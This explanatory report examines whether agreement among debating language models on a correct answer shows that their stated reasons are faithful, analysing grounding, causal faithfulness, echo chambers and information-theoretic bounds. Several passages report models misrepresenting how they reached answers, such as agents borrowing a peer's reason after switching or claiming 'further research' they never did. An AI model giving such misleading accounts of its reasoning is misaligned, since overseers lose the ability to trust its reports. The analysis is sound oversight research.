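# Does agreement on correct answers show faithful reasoning in multi-agent debate?

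## Debate, agreement and three meanings of faithful reasoning

In multi-agent debate, several large language models, often copies of the same one, work on one question and read one another's attempts. Researchers took up the method in 2023, when it raised scores on arithmetic, school mathematics and factual questions. Each debater also writes out reasons for its answer, so a debate leaves a record that reads like people arguing their way to a conclusion. Whether agreement on a correct answer is a good reason to trust that record depends on how the debaters came to agree and on what one means by a faithful reason.

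### How a consensus debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out a procedure that later studies have copied. Each agent (one running copy of a model) separately answers the same question and gives its reasoning. A program then pastes the other agents' replies into a new prompt and asks each agent for an updated response. In the school-mathematics version, this prompt also repeats the problem. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Most of the experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins, a rule that Du, Li and colleagues (2024) state in the published version of the paper. This report uses the term consensus debate for this form because the debaters themselves settle the answer, by agreement or by vote.

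One of their worked examples concerns a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answers 595 gems straight away. The other arrives at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, it changes its answer to 560, adopting the number of rubies but miscalculating the emeralds. In the third round it answers 595, and its entire stated reasoning is that it has reviewed the solutions and agrees with the other agent.

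Agents reach this kind of agreement easily. Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable", perhaps because they were trained on human feedback. With the same models and problems, rewording the prompt changed how quickly the agents converged. When the prompt presented the other agents' opinions as additional advice, and did not ask for an update based on them, the agents took longer to converge and ended with better answers on school mathematics. Some debates also settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

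In judged debate, which researchers have proposed for supervising capable models, two models argue for opposing answers before a separate judge, usually a weaker one. The judge's verdict settles the answer, whether or not the debaters agree. In one such prompt, from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater is told which answer it must defend, and the judge sees the debater's argument but never its private reasoning.

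### What "faithful" can mean

Accuracy convergence means that the debaters come to agree on an answer and that the answer is correct. It concerns answers only. About the reasons one can ask three further things:

- Grounding: how far does the evidence supplied support the claims in the stated reasoning?
- Causal faithfulness: how far does the stated reasoning reflect what actually produced the answer?
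- Validity: do the stated steps support the conclusion, whatever produced it?

The literature uses "faithful" for both grounding and causal faithfulness, which causes confusion. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), the preprint that most directly addresses the question about debate, defines faithfulness as the information that an agent's output carries about the evidence. This is grounding, which Shin measures with the Supported Faithfulness Score. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) covers systems that fetch documents and cite them in their answers. Under its definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it, which requires both grounding and causal faithfulness.

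The causal meaning is the older one in research on explaining models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

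Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations come with the right answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and that a test of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers either, because wrong predictions also have causes. They add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because no readable explanation captures a model's whole process.

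A careful reader can partly check grounding and validity by comparing a claim with the passage or following an argument line by line. Causal faithfulness is harder to check because the text can be identical whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer stored in its parameters and then found a matching document, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, and in the second it is grounded but not causally faithful.

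An experiment can sometimes expose the difference. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, left the originally cited passage in place, and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage for about 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third set, and 3% on web-based questions. The test detects citations that follow surface wording, but it does not show where the answer came from. Three other models, all trained from the same base model with rewards for correct final answers, showed no improvement in a comparison large enough to detect a shift of about seven percentage points.

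Causal faithfulness can also hold where the answer is wrong. If a model makes an arithmetic slip, writes it down, and the slip produces the answer, the reasoning is causally faithful but invalid. *RFEval* (2026) tests models by inserting reasoning that argues for an incorrect answer. A model that follows the inserted reasoning is "faithfully wrong", because its incorrect answer does reflect the written reasoning. After adjustment for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is compatible with no relation or a modest positive one.

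Validity is a weaker standard than people tend to expect. A deduction can be valid even if its premises are false or come from memory rather than the supplied evidence. A model may also give an argument that looks sound without having used it to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares a model's reasoning on paired yes/no questions that call for opposite answers. In some pairs, the model applied different geographical standards to the two questions, which let it give the same answer to both. Across eight models, a median of 18% of the pairs classed as unfaithful used the same facts both times but reasoned from them differently. A reader who saw only one of the two arguments might accept it.

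### Three agents with one right answer

The following example is invented, drug and trial included. Three agents must label a scientific claim "supported" or "refuted" from a single passage.

The claim: veradine shortens hospital stays for adults with pneumonia.

In a randomised trial of 412 adults with pneumonia, patients on veradine stayed in hospital for a median of nine days, compared with seven for patients on placebo.

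All three agents end with the correct answer, "refuted". Agent A reads the passage and writes that patients on the drug stayed two days longer than patients on placebo. Agent B writes that regulators withdrew veradine because it lengthened hospital stays. This is true in the example and it produced B's answer, but B recalled it from training; the passage contains nothing about regulators. Agent C first answers "supported", sees that both peers disagree, and switches. It would have switched whatever reasons they had given. It justifies its new answer by repeating A's sentence about the two extra days.

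| Agent | Answer | Grounding | Causal faithfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reasoning from the passage | Correct | High | High | High |
| B, reasoning from a remembered fact | Correct | None | High | High |
| C, following its peers and repeating A's reason | Correct | High | None | High |
| C, if it had written "the other two say refuted, so I agree" | Correct | None | High | Weak |

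The last row shows a candid version of agent C, which resembles the third-round reply about the treasure chest. Its validity is weak because two peers' votes give some reason to believe a claim but are not an argument about hospital stays. Candid C scores lower than the original C on grounding and validity, but only the candid version reports what happened. A metric based on grounding alone would therefore reward the original C for giving a borrowed reason that was better than its actual one.

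Agent B fails in a different way. B's sentence would pass a fact-check, and in this case nothing goes wrong. But if the trial had found shorter stays under veradine, B would still have answered "refuted" from memory, against the evidence it had been asked to use. Shin proposes that in debate, models often retrieve the correct verdict from memory, and peer pressure then changes the justification but not the verdict. B and C each illustrate one half of this proposed mechanism, but an invented example is not evidence for it.

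Agents A and C end with the same sentence. C changed its answer in the earlier rounds, which hints that it followed its peers' votes, but an argument may have persuaded it instead. Distinguishing these explanations requires an intervention, such as running C again with the peers' votes intact and their reasons replaced by irrelevant ones.

### The inference and its two forms

Whether we can infer from agents' agreement on a correct answer that their stated reasons are faithful depends on which of the three meanings of "faithful" we use. In the example, the inference fails for grounding because of B and for causal faithfulness because of C, but it holds for validity.

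It also has a weaker and a stronger version. Suppose we pick a debate at random from a collection, and then pick one agent in that debate. Let C be the event that all the agents end on the correct answer, and F the event that this agent's stated reason is faithful in the chosen sense.

The strong form is entailment, meaning that F holds whenever C holds, so one counterexample refutes it. Du and colleagues include a counterexample for causal faithfulness but do not comment on it. Asked where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born, one agent answers Spain and another Cuba. In the next round both answer Cuba, which the paper marks as correct, and both state that they can confirm this after further research. Neither agent did any research, because the procedure has no such step and each agent received only the other's reply between rounds. A school-mathematics debate that the preprint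 presents as a success is a counterexample for validity. An agent attributes its peer's answer of 4 to a calculation error, then works out 4 itself and declares it correct.

The weak form is P(F | C) > P(F), meaning that learning that the agents agree and are right raises the probability that a given reason is faithful. With a graded measure, the comparison is between average scores. Individual counterexamples do not refute this claim, and it is the one worth arguing about. But if agreement on the right answer raised the share of faithful reasons from 20% to 30%, the weak form would be true and 70% of the reasons in those cases would still be unfaithful. Anyone who wants to rely on the reasons needs to know how high P(F | C) is, as well as whether it exceeds P(F).

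Estimating either number requires scoring the reasons, but most debate studies score only the final answer. Du and colleagues introduce their mathematics experiments as a test of whether debate improves "the underlying reasoning process", but their arithmetic results report how often final answers were correct, which was 81.8% of the time with debate, 75.0% with a majority vote and no debate, and 67.0% with a single agent. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) follows the same procedure and computes accuracy from the majority answer. Such a score can also obscure how far the agents agreed, since two correct agents outvoting a dissenter get the same score as a unanimous group.

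An accuracy figure by itself is compatible with any value of P(F | C) from 0 to 1. Replacing agent A with two more copies of agent B, or the candid C with the C that borrows its reason, does not change the benchmark result. A rise in accuracy is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the exchange of reasons may have contributed little to it. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks. A plain vote on the first answers, before any agent had read another's reasoning, averaged 76.9% correct, while the best debate format they tested averaged 73.8%.

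Shin overstates the gap in claiming that the field has never asked whether debate improves the reasoning behind the answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses logic puzzles with checkable solutions and examines not only accuracy but also whether debaters base their arguments on evidence and engage with one another. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) make the milder criticism that debate studies typically judge only the final answer. They have a language model score each debater's justification and use of evidence, and compare those scores with accuracy.

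## What an agreed answer can reveal about the reasons behind it

Agreement on a correct answer is evidence that the reasons behind it are good only to the extent that the agents would have been less likely to agree on it without good reasons. We can partly work out how strong this evidence can be using arithmetic, without running experiments.

### The ceiling on what a verdict can carry

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average amount that learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely.

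If the passage given to the agents in the invented veradine trial could be any of eight equally likely versions, identifying the version takes three yes/no questions, so the uncertainty is three bits. In four versions, patients on the drug stay in hospital longer than those on placebo, and the correct verdict is "refuted". In the other four, they leave sooner, and the correct verdict is "supported". When an agent that reads correctly answers "refuted", a listener can rule out four versions. The four that remain leave two bits of uncertainty, so the verdict carried one bit about the passage. The remaining two bits include the length of the stay and the size of the trial, which the verdict does not reveal.

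An agent that misreads one passage in ten conveys only 0.53 bits. Agent B answers "refuted" from memory whatever the passage contains, so it conveys none, even though it is right about the passage it received.

That zero depends on holding the claim fixed while the passage varies. Over a benchmark of many claims, half of them true, a model that remembered every verdict and never read a passage would still give answers that match the passages, because the passages and its memory both reflect the truth. Its answers would carry one full bit of information about the evidence. Because mutual information measures association, Shin's definition of faithfulness as information about the evidence can count a model as faithful even if it never used the evidence.

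A verdict V with K possible values can carry at most log₂ K bits of information about the evidence E. This information is I(E;V) = H(V) − H(V|E), where H(V) is the uncertainty about the verdict before one sees the evidence and H(V|E) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Since H(V|E) cannot be negative, I(E;V) ≤ H(V), and H(V) is greatest when all K verdicts are equally likely, when it equals log₂ K. The limit is therefore one bit for a yes/no question, 1.58 bits for the three verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and two bits for a multiple-choice question with four options. Adding agents does not raise the limit, since a unanimous verdict from a hundred agents is still one of K. The limit matters much less for open-ended answers, since a whole number between 1 and 1,000 can carry almost ten bits.

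Shin applies this limit to debates that end in a bare vote. In Proposition 1 of the preprint, the "Vote-Aggregation Floor", Shin claims that if a procedure reduces the last round to a vote tally, the tally carries at most log₂ K bits about the evidence and its Supported Faithfulness Score goes to zero. The bit limit is correct for the winning verdict, but a full tally can carry more. For example, three agents choosing among three verdicts can produce ten different tallies, which can carry up to 3.3 bits.

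The two parts of the proposition, which it joins with the word "equivalently", are not equivalent. The score goes to zero because a tally contains no separate claims to check against the evidence, so even a verdict that carried its full 1.58 bits would score zero. Shin cites the score of 0.006 for majority-vote debate as an instance of the proposition, but the score would be just as low if the debaters had reasoned impeccably and the metric had received only their votes. The proposition therefore limits what one can learn from a verdict, but it does not show how good the discarded reasons were.

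### From a correct answer back to its source

The weak form of the inference depends instead on whether a correct answer makes it more probable that the agent worked from the passage.

Suppose that half of all agents are grounded and the other half rely on memory recall. Grounded agents are right 95% of the time and recalling agents 85%. (These figures, like the trial, are invented.) Of 1,000 agents, 475 are grounded and right, and 425 rely on recall and are right. Grounded agents therefore make up 52.8% of the 900 correct agents, so a correct answer raises the probability that an agent is grounded from 50% to 52.8%.

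The odds form of Bayes' rule extends this calculation to several agents. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, here 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. If three agents all answer correctly, the result depends on how their errors are related. Assuming that they all reason from the passage or all from memory, and that each errs independently of the others, the odds are multiplied by 1.12 once per agent, or by about 1.40 in total. The probability that they are grounded then rises to 58%. If their errors are fully shared, so that they are always right or wrong together, the two extra answers provide no further evidence and the probability stays at 53%.

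A correct answer reveals more about the reasoning behind it when the answer is hard to remember or guess. If recall is right 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.9, and the probability is 66% after one correct answer and 87% after three independent ones.

| Accuracy of recall | One correct agent | Three correct, errors independent | Three correct, errors fully shared | Three correct, only recall errors shared |
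|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 53% | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| 50% | 66% | 87% | 66% | 63% |

Agreement is informative only where the answer is hard to reach without the reasons. To become 90% sure that the agents are grounded, we would need twenty independent correct agents in the upper row and four in the lower. We start with one bit of uncertainty about whether the agents are grounded, and a single correct answer removes only about 0.002 bits of it in the upper row and 0.07 in the lower.

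Agreement on a correct answer can even be evidence against grounding. If agents who rely on long, confusing passages are right 85% of the time, while recall succeeds 95% of the time because the questions are famous, then three independent correct answers lower the probability of grounding to 42%. The weak form of the inference is false in that case. One can begin to check whether a benchmark is like this by running the model without the passages and measuring how often it is still right.

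The last column of the table is probably the most realistic one for copies of a single model, and it is the least encouraging. The 58% and 87% figures assume that agents share a way of reasoning but make errors independently, and these two assumptions are hard to reconcile. If each agent's way of reasoning were chosen independently, its peers' success would be no evidence about it, and the figure would fall back to 53% or 66%. But copies of one model that all answer from memory are using the same memory, so when it is wrong, all three are wrong. If only the errors of recall are shared, while misreadings of the passage stay independent, three agents answering from memory are all correct as often as one is, but three agents reading the passage are all correct less often than one is. Agreement among three on the correct answer then supports grounding slightly less than a single correct answer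 does.

All these figures also assume an answer key. Without one, a user who sees three agents agree does not know whether their answer is correct. For a yes/no question with independent errors and recall no better than chance, the probability is 77% given agreement alone, compared with 87% when the agreed answer is known to be correct. With fully shared errors, the agents always agree, so agreement provides no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

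### Why copies of one model count for less than their number

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (NeurIPS 2024), Estornell and Liu explain mathematically why copies reinforce one another. They suppose that a model reading a question infers a latent concept, roughly what the question is about and how to understand it, and then writes a reply that fits this concept. Their key assumption is that the question's wording and the other agents' replies influence the model's reply only through this concept.

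Peers' replies therefore influence an agent by changing how probable it finds each concept. The agent starts with the weight it would have given each concept on its own, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each peer's reply under that concept. Suppose an agent on its own finds the correct reading of a question four times as probable as a mistaken one. It then sees three replies, each twice as probable under the mistaken reading as under the correct one. Together, the replies multiply the odds of the mistaken reading by eight, so the agent now finds it twice as probable as the correct one. If the three replies come from copies that made the same error, the agent has in effect counted one error three times.

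Estornell and Liu use this set-up to prove what they call an echo-chamber effect. When all the agents are the same model with the same settings, the probability that a round of debate leaves the most likely concept unchanged approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. A related theorem shows that as the number of similar replies increases, the concept they share comes to determine what an agent writes next, while the question and the minority's replies lose their influence. They also define a misconception as a false concept that a model prefers to the true one on more than half of the questions that the true one generates, and show that the expected correctness of the final round falls as more agents share the same misconception. They add that using more agents would not solve this problem, because models trained on much the same data are likely to have the same misconception.

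The echo-chamber results hold in the limit of very many agents, but most debates use three to five, so the results indicate the effect's direction but not its size in practice. The direction is what matters for the Bayes calculation, because an evaluator who multiplies likelihood ratios for three copies makes the same mistake as the agent in the example.

Chang and Chang (2026) make a similar argument in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording AI systems' reasoning so that others can audit it. They use the term "modal basin" for the region of familiar, high-probability continuations that a model falls into by default. They argue that because repeated samples from one model come from closely related distributions, agreement among them "may be a property of the basin, not of the world". They base this on how language models generate text and do not measure how often it happens. Their argument suggests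 assigning the agents opposing roles as a remedy, since a model prompted to argue the other side will produce things that it would seldom have written without that prompt.

The other obvious remedy is to use different models. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* had each of six models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses, then calculated how many errors each pair would make if the right answer were always chosen whenever at least one of the two models gave it. Such perfect selection would remove between 18% and 77% of the errors, depending on the pair and the task, and the reduction tended to be larger for models from different companies. If the two models had shared all their errors, the reduction would have been 0%. Different models thus fall somewhere between the independent and fully shared columns of the table, and their exact position has to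 be measured.

### Whether exchanging answers moves agents towards the truth

The discussion so far would also apply to agents that answered only once. Debate adds rounds of revision, and agents that revise towards the truth might do so because better reasons persuaded them. Two theories of debate conflict on whether revision helps at all.

Choi and colleagues found in their experiments that a plain vote did better than debate on average. They explain this with a model in which each agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that chose it. Suppose an agent has weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If it then reads five answers, including its own, and all five are right, its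 belief rises to 80%. If only one of the five is right, its belief falls to 40%.

On average, though, the agent's belief in the right answer stays the same, provided that the agents whose answers it reads hold the same average belief. Let S be the agent's total weight, p its belief in the right answer, and n the number of answers it reads. On average n·p of these are right, so its expected new belief is (S·p + n·p)/(S + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that it can change from round to round but its expected next value is always its present value. On average, debate in this model misleads agents as much as it corrects them.

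Voting can still raise accuracy under the same assumptions without improving any agent's reasoning. If each agent is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of five agents is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

The model leaves out agents' reasons, which matter for the question of faithfulness. An agent updates only on counts of answers, so replacing every argument in the debate with nonsense would not change the mathematics if the answers stayed the same. Choi and colleagues suggest that for open-ended tasks, the counts could become measures of similarity between replies, including overlap in their reasoning. Even then, an agent would weigh how similar the reasons are, not whether the evidence supports them.

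In real debates, Choi and colleagues find that the average accuracy of their five agents stays essentially flat over the rounds, as the theorem predicts. This supports the mechanism only indirectly, because the average would also stay flat if good and bad arguments happened to cancel out. Their result on arithmetic problems with the small Qwen model fits the theorem less well. A single agent was right 81% of the time and a vote on the first answers 99%, but the vote after three rounds of full debate was right only 67% of the time. If debate were merely neutral, it should not have made the group less accurate than one agent working alone.

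Two of their variations break the neutrality. In one, agents that reach the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. On formal-logic questions this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%, but it requires someone who already knows the answer. In the other, which needs no answer key, each agent adopts the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability in each round and otherwise writes a new reply. Over two rounds of full debate this raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. By design, this gain comes from agents copying the majority. An agent that copies has no other reason for its answer, so any argument it gives did not produce that answer.

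Hu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about debate and voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two theories. Hu and colleagues use latent concepts and make much the same independence assumption as Estornell and Liu. They also require the first round to contain a "correct seed", at least one reply that fits the true concept better than any false one. Given a seed, the expected correctness of the next round is strictly higher than without one, and under some further technical conditions the debate ends with the right answer more often than a majority vote on the first replies.

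Yoa and colleagues regard the theories as compatible descriptions of different situations. In their view, debate is neutral when agents are symmetric, meaning that each believes on average what its neighbours believe, but it can amplify a reply that is distinctly more informative than the rest. The theories differ in how they weigh replies. A correct answer may well be present in the first round of Choi's model too, but it counts for one, like any other answer. In Hu's model, a reply's weight depends on how much better its content fits one concept than another. The agent in the earlier example began at four to one for the correct reading. If it sees two replies that favour the mistake by two to one and one that favours the truth by ten to one, it ends at ten to one for the truth. The one good reply outweighs the other two, which could not happen if every reply counted equally.

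The two theories disagree about whether a right reply influences agents more than a wrong one, which is close to asking whether agents respond to reasons. Hu's account gives more reason to trust the agents' stated reasons, but only to a limited extent, because a seed only has to fit the true concept. A confidently remembered fact can do this as well as a careful reading of the passage, and a debate that amplified it would beat the vote while moving every agent away from the evidence. The echo-chamber theorems, which use nearly the same mathematics, also show that enough similar wrong replies will outweigh any seed of fixed strength. Experiments on how debaters change their answers are needed to determine which theory fits actual language models.

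### What goes missing when agents agree

A debate's consensus also leaves out the points on which the agents differed. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* includes a proof that discarding these points can never help an ideal judge. The judge must choose between two answers and has the two debaters' initial reasoning. It also sees either everything the debaters wrote to each other or only what remains after a filter removes whatever they did not agree on. The proof shows that the judge's lowest achievable error rate is at least as high with the filtered messages as with the full ones.

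A judge with the full messages could apply the filter itself, ignore the rest, and decide exactly as a judge who sees only the filtered messages would. Its best possible error rate therefore cannot be higher than the other judge's.

The paper's own proof uses the data processing inequality to show that the filtered messages carry no more information about the right answer than the full ones. It then treats the error rate as falling whenever information rises, which is not true in general. Suppose two witnesses are asked a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. One always answers and is right 89% of the time, while the other knows the truth in 55% of cases and otherwise stays silent. The first supplies 0.50 bits and leaves the judge with an error rate of 11%. The second supplies 0.55 bits but leaves an error rate of 22.5%, because the judge has to guess whenever this witness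 is silent. The proof's conclusion still holds, because one judge's messages are a function of the other's, and the simple argument covers that case.

The same gap explains why the paper gives two conditions for the filter to do actual harm. In the appendix, the filter only has to discard some information about the answer. In the main text, the discarded disagreements must be ones that would sometimes have overturned the judge's decision, and this is the correct condition. Suppose the agreed part of the veradine debate leaves a judge 70% confident in "refuted". The filter dropped an exchange in which one agent objected that the patients on the drug were older and the other disputed this. If that exchange would have lowered the judge's confidence to 40%, dropping it changes the verdict. If it would have lowered it only to 60%, the verdict and the benchmark score stay the same, even though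 the judge has lost a real consideration about the trial.

The theorem assumes a judge who uses every message perfectly. A fluent bad argument can mislead actual judges, so a filter might help them. The comparison also holds the messages fixed, but debaters who know they must agree may never raise an objection.

Agents can also lose information without any filter if they reach the same belief too easily. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) considered two people who begin with the same beliefs, receive different private information, and take turns announcing how probable they think an event is, each revising after hearing the other. If each could have learned only finitely many things, they must reach the same probability after finitely many announcements, but it may differ from the one they would have reached by telling each other what they know.

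Suppose one of a hospital's four wards had an outbreak. Anna knows which ward a certain patient was in, Ben knows which ward had the outbreak, and all combinations are equally likely. Each estimates a 75% chance that the patient was outside the outbreak ward and tells the other. Anna would have said 75% whichever ward the patient was in, so Ben learns nothing from her estimate, and she learns nothing from his for the same reason. They agree immediately, and more rounds of sharing estimates would not change either one's mind. But if Anna told Ben the patient's ward, he would know whether the patient was outside the outbreak ward.

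The claim is true in three cases out of four. In those cases, an observer would see two people agree on the correct verdict, each with an honest and sensible reason (three of the four wards were safe). In the fourth case, the observer would see the same agreement and hear the same reasons, but both people would be wrong. Pooling what they know would supply the 0.81 bits needed to settle the claim, but their agreement supplies none of that information.

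The example depends on the outbreak being equally likely in each ward. Suppose instead that both know the probabilities for the four wards are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Anna's figure is now 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the patient's ward, so when she announces 70%, Ben can work out which ward she means and settle the question. An exact probability can therefore reveal the information behind it. But if Anna can say only "probably true", as in a debate that passes on only verdicts, she says it in all four cases and Ben learns nothing about the ward.

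Consensus debaters send one another their reasons, so they can do what Anna and Ben could not. This helps only if the recipient uses the fact in the message, in this case the name of the ward, and not just the verdict.

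## The data processing bound on closed debate

Debaters can pass on only what their messages contain. If an agent reads a passage and reports only its verdict, another agent that sees only that report cannot recover the facts behind the verdict, however well it reasons. Shin bases the preprint's central theorem on this observation and concludes that debate tends to weaken the link between what debaters write and the evidence they received. The mathematics is standard and holds for the debates it describes, but it covers fewer debates than Shin suggests and proves less about them.

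### The theorem and its proof

Let E be the evidence supplied for a claim, and let Oᵗ be everything that all the agents write in round t. O⁰ is their first answers, O¹ is what they write after reading those answers, and so on. Shin defines the group's faithfulness in round t as I(E;Oᵗ), the number of bits that the round's outputs carry about the evidence. Theorem 1 states that this number cannot rise from one round to the next:

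I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ)

Shin lists four conditions for the theorem:

- Shared parameters: the same model writes every step.
- Evidence given once: the agents receive E at the start and never again.
- Dependence on the last round only: what the agents write in round t+1 depends on Oᵗ and the model's parameters, and on nothing else.
- Symmetric aggregation: the procedure treats all the agents' outputs alike when it combines them.

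A debate is closed if the agents see the source evidence E only when producing their initial outputs O⁰, and in each later round see only the previous round's outputs. The evidence and outputs then form a Markov chain, E → O⁰ → O¹ → …, in which each step depends on the past only through the step just before it. By the data processing inequality, each round's outputs cannot carry more information about the evidence than the previous round's outputs do.

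The proof takes a few lines. Write I(E;X|Z) for what X still reveals about the evidence to someone who already knows Z. The information in two successive rounds together equals what the earlier round carries plus whatever the later round adds to it. It also equals what the later round carries plus whatever the earlier round adds to that. Therefore

I(E;Oᵗ) + I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹|Oᵗ) = I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) + I(E;Oᵗ|Oᵗ⁺¹)

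In a closed debate the agents write round t+1 from round t alone. Someone who already has round t learns nothing more about the evidence from round t+1, so I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹|Oᵗ) is zero. Rearranging what remains gives

I(E;Oᵗ) − I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) = I(E;Oᵗ|Oᵗ⁺¹)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, which proves the theorem. It also gives the exact loss, which is the information a reader who has only the new outputs would gain from seeing the old ones.

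This proof does not use shared parameters or symmetric aggregation. Shin partly acknowledges this, writing that a debate between different models stays under the ceiling I(E;O⁰) as long as no new evidence enters. Yet Shin excludes from the theorem mixture-of-experts, which sends different inputs to different parts of a model, because those parts have different parameters. Shin also excludes self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common. But that vote uses only the sampled answers, so by the same inequality it cannot carry more information about the evidence than they do.

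Shin also writes both sides of the inequality as expected values. This adds nothing, because mutual information is already an average over all possible evidence and outputs. For the same reason, the theorem does not constrain any single debate. Suppose the evidence is one yes/no fact, with both values equally likely. The debaters misreport it 10% of the time in the first round, and the second round reverses 10% of the reports at random. The information that the reports carry about the evidence falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. Still, in ten debates out of 1,000, the second round corrects a false report from the first.

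### Perfect accuracy while information falls

In a variation on the invented veradine example, the agents receive three passages, each describing one trial of the drug. Each trial was either large or small and found either shorter or longer hospital stays. A passage is therefore one of four equally likely kinds, which takes two bits to identify, and the three passages together contain six bits. The question is whether most of the trials found shorter stays. The answer is "yes" for 32 of the 64 possible combinations and "no" for the rest.

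In the first round every agent lists the result and the size of each trial and then answers correctly. These outputs carry all six bits. In the second round the agents mention only the three results, which leaves three bits. In the last round they write only "yes" or "no", which leaves one bit. Someone who reads "yes" can rule out half of the 64 combinations but cannot tell the other 32 apart. The agents agree and are right in every round, so accuracy would be 100% throughout.

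If the final answers always match the evidence, they must carry at least the one bit that separates "yes" from "no". But the other five of the six bits can be lost without affecting the score.

Shin calls this pattern the Debate Trap. A system exhibits it if, between an earlier and a later round, accuracy drops by no more than some tolerance while faithfulness drops by more than some margin. Read literally, the definition allows any positive tolerance, even 100 percentage points, so it would also include a debate whose accuracy collapsed. It captures the intended pattern only if the evaluator fixes a small tolerance beforehand.

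### What the inequality leaves open

Shin promised to add a test of self-consistency in a later version of the preprint. Neither that version nor a published reply to the theorem seems to have appeared by October 2026. Published work is relevant to whether real debates are closed. The objections about how much a closed debate must lose, and about individual agents, follow from the definitions alone, and Shin concedes part of them.

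The theorem allows information to be lost but does not require it. If the agents in the example repeat the full list of results and sizes in every round, their outputs carry six bits throughout the debate. When summarising the results, however, Shin writes that information in closed debates "monotonically erodes". This is a prediction about how debaters behave, and it may be true, but it needs evidence of what they leave out.

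In the theorem's last clause, Shin does claim that loss is certain, making the inequality strict, whenever the step from one round to the next is many-to-one, meaning that different inputs can produce the same output. Shin's examples are majority votes and summaries. The clause is false. Suppose each first-round output states a trial's result and opens with one of four greetings chosen at random, and the next round drops the greeting. Four different outputs now lead to the same one, but no information about the evidence is lost because the greeting had nothing to do with the trial.

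Majority voting provides a counterexample too. Suppose the evidence determines a yes/no answer, with both answers equally likely. Two agents always vote correctly, and a third votes by coin toss. The majority is always right, so it carries one bit about the evidence, the same as the three separate votes, because taking the majority discards only the coin toss.

Shin's formula for the size of the loss handles this correctly. It measures how much the discarded detail would still reveal about the evidence to someone who has seen what was kept, which is the same quantity as in the proof above. The loss is zero whenever the discarded detail would reveal nothing more to that person, so Shin is wrong to state that it is zero only if the step is one-to-one. Written replies usually contain relevant facts that a tally drops, so votes on real debates will nearly always lose some information, and the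 winning verdict retains at most log₂ K bits. But this loss depends on what the debaters wrote and does not follow from voting alone.

The theorem also concerns the group's outputs taken together, whereas the question about faithful reasons usually concerns a single agent's output. Suppose one agent first reports only the result of the first trial, and another reports only the result of the second. After reading each other's replies, both agents report both results. Each agent's output has gone from one bit to two, while the group's total has stayed at two. Debate can therefore improve each agent's output, as its advocates hope, without violating the theorem.

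The total and the average per agent can even move in opposite directions. With a third agent who reports the third trial, the group starts with three bits. If all three agents then report only the first two results, the total falls to two bits while each agent's own output rises from one to two. Shin notes that the total and the average differ and states the theorem for the total. But the definition of the Debate Trap uses the average, which can rise without violating the theorem. For a single agent, the theorem implies only that its later outputs cannot carry more than the whole group's first round did.

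### Whether real debates are closed

The argument so far assumes that agents never see the evidence again, but the prompts used in actual debates suggest that they do. Shin nevertheless describes the assumed protocol as standard, and a table in the preprint marks multi-agent debate as satisfying all four conditions.

In the school-mathematics debates of Du and colleagues, the prompt for each later round repeats the problem, which contains all the evidence the agents receive. An agent in the last round can still read, for example, that a chest held 175 diamonds and 35 fewer rubies, even if its peers have dropped one of those numbers. The Markov condition therefore fails in this procedure, which later studies copied.

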